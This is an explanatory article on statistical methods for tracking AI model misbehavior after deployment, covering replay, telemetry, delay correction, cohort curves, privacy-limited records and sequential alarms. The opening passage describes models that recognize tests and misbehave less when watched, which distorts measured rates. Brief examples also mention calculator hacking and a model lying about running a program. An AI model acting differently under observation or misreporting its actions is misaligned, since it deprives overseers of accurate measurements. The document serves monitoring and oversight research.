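A model's ability to recognize tests can create false drift. For example, an old version might misbehave in 2% of cases, and a new version might do the same in real use but never misbehave when it recognizes a test. If the new version recognizes a test half the time, the measured rate will fall to 1%. But a recognizable test does not always distort the result. Two AI judges gave Kaplan's questions an average of 6 out of 7 for resembling a test, but the questions that looked most like tests showed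 just as much drift as the others.

Replay reduces this problem, but its prompts also become outdated. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead of recent ChatGPT traffic, the average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. With the older prompts, they could still predict which of two models would misbehave less in 64% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders can therefore use public conversations to learn something about how models compare, but not to estimate precisely how often a deployed model misbehaves.

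### What telemetry adds

Some failures appear only in real use. OpenAI does not expect its replay method to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has a 90% chance of not appearing in a sample of one million, but a service with 100 million daily conversations would produce about ten cases a day.

Telemetry also includes users' reactions, which can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to find such failures from users' responses. For example, a company could write a new test after a user complains that the model lied about running a program. Only live records can show how many people a failure affects and whether they change how they use the product.

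Checking the tests also requires live records. OpenAI found the 21-fold error for calculator hacking only because it measured the same behavior after release. In its records, the typical category also varied more within a single model's deployment than between one model and the next, although updates to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) may have caused some of that variation. A single test on release day would have missed this variation.

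## Which estimators a lab should use

Replay and randomized comparisons measure how a model behaves, but a lab also needs to know how much harm occurs in live use, how soon new accounts cause trouble and whether incidents are rising. No single estimator measures all of these, so the table gives a default for each question.

| Question | Data needed | Default estimator | Main assumption | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
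| Has the model changed? | Stored prompts with their context, both model versions, one classifier | Replay: difference in flagged replies to the same prompts | The replay system matches the live product | Replay the new model's own live conversations and compare with its live rate |
| Has the burden grown? | All conversations, with dates of flags and confirmations | Delay-corrected total, without standardization | Delays and detection have not changed | Score an overlap sample with the old and new classifiers |
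| How soon do new accounts misuse the system? | Signup, first misuse, date of and reason for exit | Aalen–Johansen curve for each signup cohort, read at equal tenure | Accounts whose records end early resemble those still under observation | Tipping-point analysis |
| Do long-standing users differ? | Every account from signup, including closed ones | Rates by tenure within the same calendar month, with delayed entry | Accounts that enter the data late resemble others of the same tenure | Compare the first months of users who later stayed and users who later left |
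| Are incidents rising this month? | Dates of event, discovery and report | Nowcast with a range | New reports arrive as quickly as old ones did | Compare past nowcasts with the final counts |

Labs already use some of these methods. OpenAI said in June 2026 that it had started using replay in its pre-release safety reviews. Anthropic applied the same classifiers to every month of its disempowerment data. Both companies have grouped users by signup date in usage studies.

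The other defaults are Aalen–Johansen curves for misuse, delayed entry for old accounts, and nowcasts of a lab's own incidents. These are inferences from epidemiology, though related methods have been tried on some AI data from outside the labs' telemetry. Abraham and colleagues corrected public incident counts for delay. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* applied Kaplan–Meier to experimental runs, but notes that its controlled setting is not a proxy for full deployment.

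### A dashboard whose trend reverses twice

A company's dashboard shows that flagged conversations fell from 1.25% in one quarter to 1.05% in the next. The dashboard counts a flag only after a reviewer has confirmed it. Reviewers have finished the earlier quarter but not the later one, and this soon after a quarter ends they have usually confirmed only 70% of its eventual total. Dividing 1.05% by 0.7 gives 1.5%, so the rate has risen.

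Over the same period, personal conversations grew from 10% to 20% of use, and the rest were about coding. So far, reviewers have confirmed flags in 0.2625% of the latest coding conversations and 4.2% of the personal ones. After the delay correction, these rates are 0.375% and 6%, down from 0.5% and 8% a quarter earlier. If personal conversations had stayed at 10% of use, the overall rate would be 0.9 × 0.375% + 0.1 × 6% = 0.94%, which is 25% lower than in the previous quarter.

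| | Earlier quarter | Latest quarter | Change | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed so far | 1.25% | 1.05% | −16% | Reviewers' progress as well as harm |
| Corrected for delay | 1.25% | 1.5% | +20% | Harm per conversation in actual use |
| Corrected for delay, at the old mix | 1.25% | 0.94% | −25% | Behavior within each kind of conversation |

To decide how many reviewers it needs, the company should multiply the number of conversations by 1.5%. If use grew from 10 million to 12 million conversations, the flagged total rose from 125,000 to 180,000, or by 44%. To decide whether to roll back the model, the company should use 0.94%, which is no reason to roll it back.

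Both conclusions depend on the 70% figure. If reviewers have actually confirmed 84% of the flags, the corrected rate is 1.25% and there has been no rise. The fall at the old mix is less sensitive to this figure, since it disappears only if they have confirmed about 53% or less.

The calculation also assumes equal delays in both groups. If the overall 70% is right but reviewers have already finished all the coding flags, the corrected personal rate is 6.45% and the rate at the old mix is 0.88%. If they have instead finished all the personal flags, the rate at the old mix is 1.16%. That rate falls in both cases, but the drop could be anywhere from 7% to 30%.

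Stable detection matters just as much. If the classifier now catches a quarter fewer harmful conversations than before, the measured rate would fall from 1.25% to 0.94% even if the model hadn't changed. An overlap sample would reveal this. The people within each group may also have changed, so the company should replay stored prompts before concluding that the model has improved.

A company with three figures may be tempted to publish the most flattering one. It can avoid this by deciding in advance which figure to use for each question. Williams and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses about replay and fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the live results, although they had updated part of the method after the model's release.

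### The minimum record

Replay needs stored prompts. The other defaults need only a few fields for each account, linked by a pseudonymous account number.

| Field | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Signup date | Analysts cannot compare cohorts at equal tenure |
| First and last dates under observation | The risk set includes accounts that nobody was observing |
| Reason for exit | A ban, a voluntary departure and the end of the records look the same |
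| Date of each event | Old incidents appear in the month of their report |
| Dates of detection and report | Analysts cannot estimate delays |
| Model version | Changes in the model blur into the general trend |
| Classifier version | A change in detection looks like drift |

Missing fields limit how a conversation dataset can be analyzed. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used two public collections of chatbot conversations, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, to measure whether users stop a conversation after a refusal. WildChat includes the time, the exact model version and a hashed IP address for each conversation. LMSYS-Chat-1M, collected in 2023, has no timestamps or user identifiers, so Kireyev could not adjust its results for calendar date or group its conversations by user.

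Kireyev's results also show why labs should record the reason for each exit. The study compared very similar prompts that the same model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. In 7 of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with enough data, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. Conversations that end after a refusal are therefore a poor match for those that continue, and an analyst who treats them as alike ignores informative censoring.

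### Privacy and short retention

A detailed record of every conversation would put users' privacy at risk. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists the trade-off between privacy and detail among the barriers to monitoring. Unusual wording can identify a person even after names are removed. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) therefore recommends restricting access and keeping as little data as possible.

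Conversation text is often deleted quickly. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) reports that the providers' terms for the study's researchers allowed retention only for abuse monitoring, typically for up to 30 days. Such a limit mainly affects late reports. In the reporting-triangle example, 30% of events came to light two or three months after they happened, and under a 30-day limit reviewers could no longer read those conversations.

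A company can solve part of this problem by scoring each conversation before deleting it, then keeping only the score and the dates. Hicke and Tomlinson analyzed Copilot conversations in a similar way. Automatic filters removed personal details, classifiers processed the text, and the analysis used only the classifier outputs and other measurements. Every published figure covered more than 200 users.

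The company can then combine the scores into a cohort table. Each row is one combination of signup month, month of tenure, account type and model version, and the columns give the number of accounts at risk, accounts entering observation, first events, and exits by reason. A second table counts conversations and flags by month and topic, and a third counts events by month and reporting delay. These tables are enough for Kaplan–Meier and Aalen–Johansen curves, delayed entry, standardization and nowcasts, because these methods all use ratios of counts.

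A company that keeps only aggregated tables cannot rescore old conversations with a new classifier, replay prompts, or compute censoring weights, which require individual histories. Keeping a small sample of full conversations for longer, with users' consent and under strict access controls, would preserve some of these options.

Even aggregated tables can expose people if the groups are small. *CanaryBench* (2026), which tests whether summaries of conversations leak private details, recommends a minimum group size and uses 25 in its experiments. It also suggests considering differential privacy, which adds random noise to counts so that one person's presence makes little difference to the result.

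Adding noise to counts and withholding small counts both affect rare events most. Noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 hardly matters for a count of 1,000, but it can hide a rise from two cases to four. If a company withholds counts below 25, a harm that rises from 20 cases a month to 30 will look like a sudden outbreak. Merging small groups or reporting by quarter avoids this but delays the warning.

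Privacy settings can also change who is in the data. The main analysis by Williams and colleagues included only ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their conversations to improve its models, and left out Temporary Chats and business accounts. If cautious users increasingly opt out, the remaining sample will change even if ChatGPT's users as a whole do not.

Testing models on public prompts avoids using private records, but the estimates are rough. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that 95% of the rates it predicted from WildChat were within a factor of about 11 of the live rates, which is far too imprecise to measure a trend like the one in the dashboard example.

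### Many events from one account

One participant in the workshops held by Rao and colleagues called the recording of uncertainty in monitoring "underappreciated, in fact, ignored". A common mistake is treating flags as independent when one account can produce hundreds.

Suppose a company records 1,000 flags in March, each from a different account. In April, another 1,000 accounts have one flag each, and one further account has 100. If all flags were independent, the standard error of the change would be √(1,000 + 1,100) = 46, and the rise of 100 would be statistically significant. Treating accounts as the independent units gives a standard error of √(1,000 + 1,000 + 100²) = 110, which is larger than the rise, so the rise is not statistically significant.

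When accounts have similar numbers of conversations, the variance of an average rate is larger than the usual formula implies by a factor known as the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of conversations per account and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within an account. With 50 conversations per account and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 5.9, so 59,000 conversations are worth about 10,000 independent ones.

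The effect can be much larger in real data. One of Kireyev's datasets contained almost 30,000 conversations between 10,130 users and GPT-3.5-turbo. In it, refusals seemed to make users 8.2 percentage points more likely to continue. Treating the conversations as independent would give a 95% interval of about 6 to 10 points. Grouping them by user multiplied the standard error by 6.55 and widened the interval to −5.9 to 22.2. Kireyev attributes the apparent effect to persistent users who kept retrying refused requests.

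An account-level bootstrap accounts for this dependence without a formula. The analyst repeatedly draws whole accounts at random, with replacement, and recalculates the estimate each time. The spread of these estimates shows the uncertainty. If a company keeps only aggregated tables, it can instead store the sum of squared flag counts across accounts, which the calculation for March and April uses.

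Neither method works well with very few accounts. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) analyzed 202 conversations from four users and found 67 pairs of measures that seemed related. Only 35 still seemed related after a correction for dependence within conversations, and eight of those changed sign in at least one analysis that left out a single user. Removing the most active accounts one at a time is a similarly easy check for a dashboard.

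### Very rare events

If a company finds no cases of a severe harm in n independent conversations, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n. For 10 million conversations, the limit is 0.3 per million, or 0.6 per million if the classifier catches only half of the cases.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much a test with no harmful replies should change someone's beliefs about the harm rate. Suppose the rate is either 1% or half that. A clean result on 520 prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.07, which is strong evidence for the lower one. If the rate is either 0.1% or half that, the same result multiplies the odds by 0.77, which is hardly any evidence. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Telemetry contains far more conversations than that, but the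 same limit applies if people have to read each one.

Trends in small counts are just as uncertain. If a harm occurs eight times over two months at a constant rate, there is a 14% chance that at least six of the cases fall in the second month, which would make the rate look as if it had at least tripled.

Zero counts also make it impossible to calculate a ratio between two periods. Williams and colleagues handled this by estimating the rate as (K + ½)/(N + 1), where K is the number of events and N the number of conversations. When there are no events, this estimate depends only on the sample size, which can create another artifact. Zero cases in 100,000 conversations give about 0.5 per 100,000, while zero in 400,000 give about 0.125, an apparent fourfold fall. Williams and colleagues used the adjusted rates for descriptive comparisons but scored their main hypothesis tests against the raw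 counts.

### Repeated looks at a dashboard

Dolin and colleagues argue that monitoring of medical AI should use statistical tests with known error rates. They cite a review that found surveillance plans for only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. One of their proposed tests raises an alarm only if there is good evidence that

performance before − performance now > τ,

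where τ is the largest decline that the operator is willing to tolerate, chosen in advance. Such a tolerance would also be useful for chatbots, because with millions of conversations even a trivial change is statistically significant. The paper excludes language models, so this use is an extension of its argument.

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate keeps that rate only if the company runs it once. If the company tests each week's new data separately, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^52, or 93%. If it instead runs five evenly spaced tests on the same accumulating data, the chance is about 14%. Dolin and colleagues mention sequential testing and control charts. One such chart, CUSUM, adds up small deviations until the total crosses a limit. But Dolin and colleagues class control charts as heuristics and note that heuristics often lack formal guarantees on error rates.

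If a lab plans its looks at the data in advance, it can use the group-sequential boundaries described in *The Statistical Compass* (2026), which make the cutoff stricter. For five evenly spaced looks, a common version requires a difference of 2.41 standard errors at each look instead of the usual 1.96.

A dashboard that people can check at any time needs an anytime-valid test. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) defines anytime validity as a limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long monitoring continues.

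One test keeps a running score that starts at 1. To detect a rise in the flagged rate from 1.25% to 1.5%, the company multiplies the score by 1.5/1.25 = 1.2 for each flagged conversation and by 98.5/98.75 = 0.9975 for each unflagged one. It raises an alarm when the score reaches 20. If the true rate is still 1.25% or lower, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most 1/20, or 5%. This limit comes from Ville's inequality, which *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) recommends as a basis for continuous monitoring. If the rate has risen to 1.5%, the alarm takes about 12,600 conversations on average.

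Lowering the threshold would give the company a faster alarm but make false alarms more likely. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats this tradeoff as the central problem of monitoring after release.

The guarantee also assumes independent conversations, so a company should use only one randomly chosen conversation per account. A flagged conversation still awaiting review looks like an unflagged one, which lowers the score. Entering conversations only after review avoids this but delays the alarm.

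*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) points out that some existing anytime-valid monitors cover only one fixed model. A company that updates its model can restart the score with each release if it divides the 5% among versions, for instance by allowing 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second and half the previous share for each later one. An alarm can still come from new users or a new classifier, so the company should investigate the cause before it rolls back the model.

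### The case for simple rates

A team responding to an incident may not have time to build a statistical model, but it can count flags within minutes. Outsiders can understand and reproduce the result. Simple rates also give analysts fewer ways to steer the answer.

More complex methods don't always perform better. Williams and colleagues found no evidence that, across all categories, replay predicted GPT-5.4's misbehavior more accurately than assuming the previous model's rates would continue (p = 0.66). Even after adjusting incident counts, Abraham and colleagues concluded that methods like theirs were inadequate for judging risk without experts.

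These results are a reason to test complex methods, but they do not make raw rates safe. A forecast that repeats the previous rate can never predict a change. Replay came closer than the previous rate in 8 of the 11 categories where the actual rate changed at least 1.5-fold. A raw rate also depends on assumptions, stated or not. For example, reading the dashboard's 1.05% as the current rate of harm assumes that reviewers will confirm no more flags.

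In a sample of riskier prompts from Kireyev's data, one fixed version of GPT-4 Turbo refused 8.4% of requests in November 2023 and 25.4% in March 2024. But the date added almost nothing to the prediction of refusals once the analysis controlled for each prompt's content and risk score. The rise probably came mostly from changes in what users asked, although a simple chart of refusal rates would make the model look three times as cautious.

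Many corrections are almost as simple to calculate as the raw rate. Those in the dashboard example take one division and one weighted average. To compare new accounts fairly, a company can calculate the share that misuse the service within 28 days of signing up, using only cohorts that are at least 28 days old. It can avoid a nowcast by leaving the latest months off a chart, but the warning will then come later.

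Censoring weights and Fine–Gray models require more data and are harder to explain, so a lab should use them only when enough accounts leave to affect a decision. Whatever method it chooses, it should publish the raw counts next to the corrected figures so others can see how much of the trend comes from the correction.
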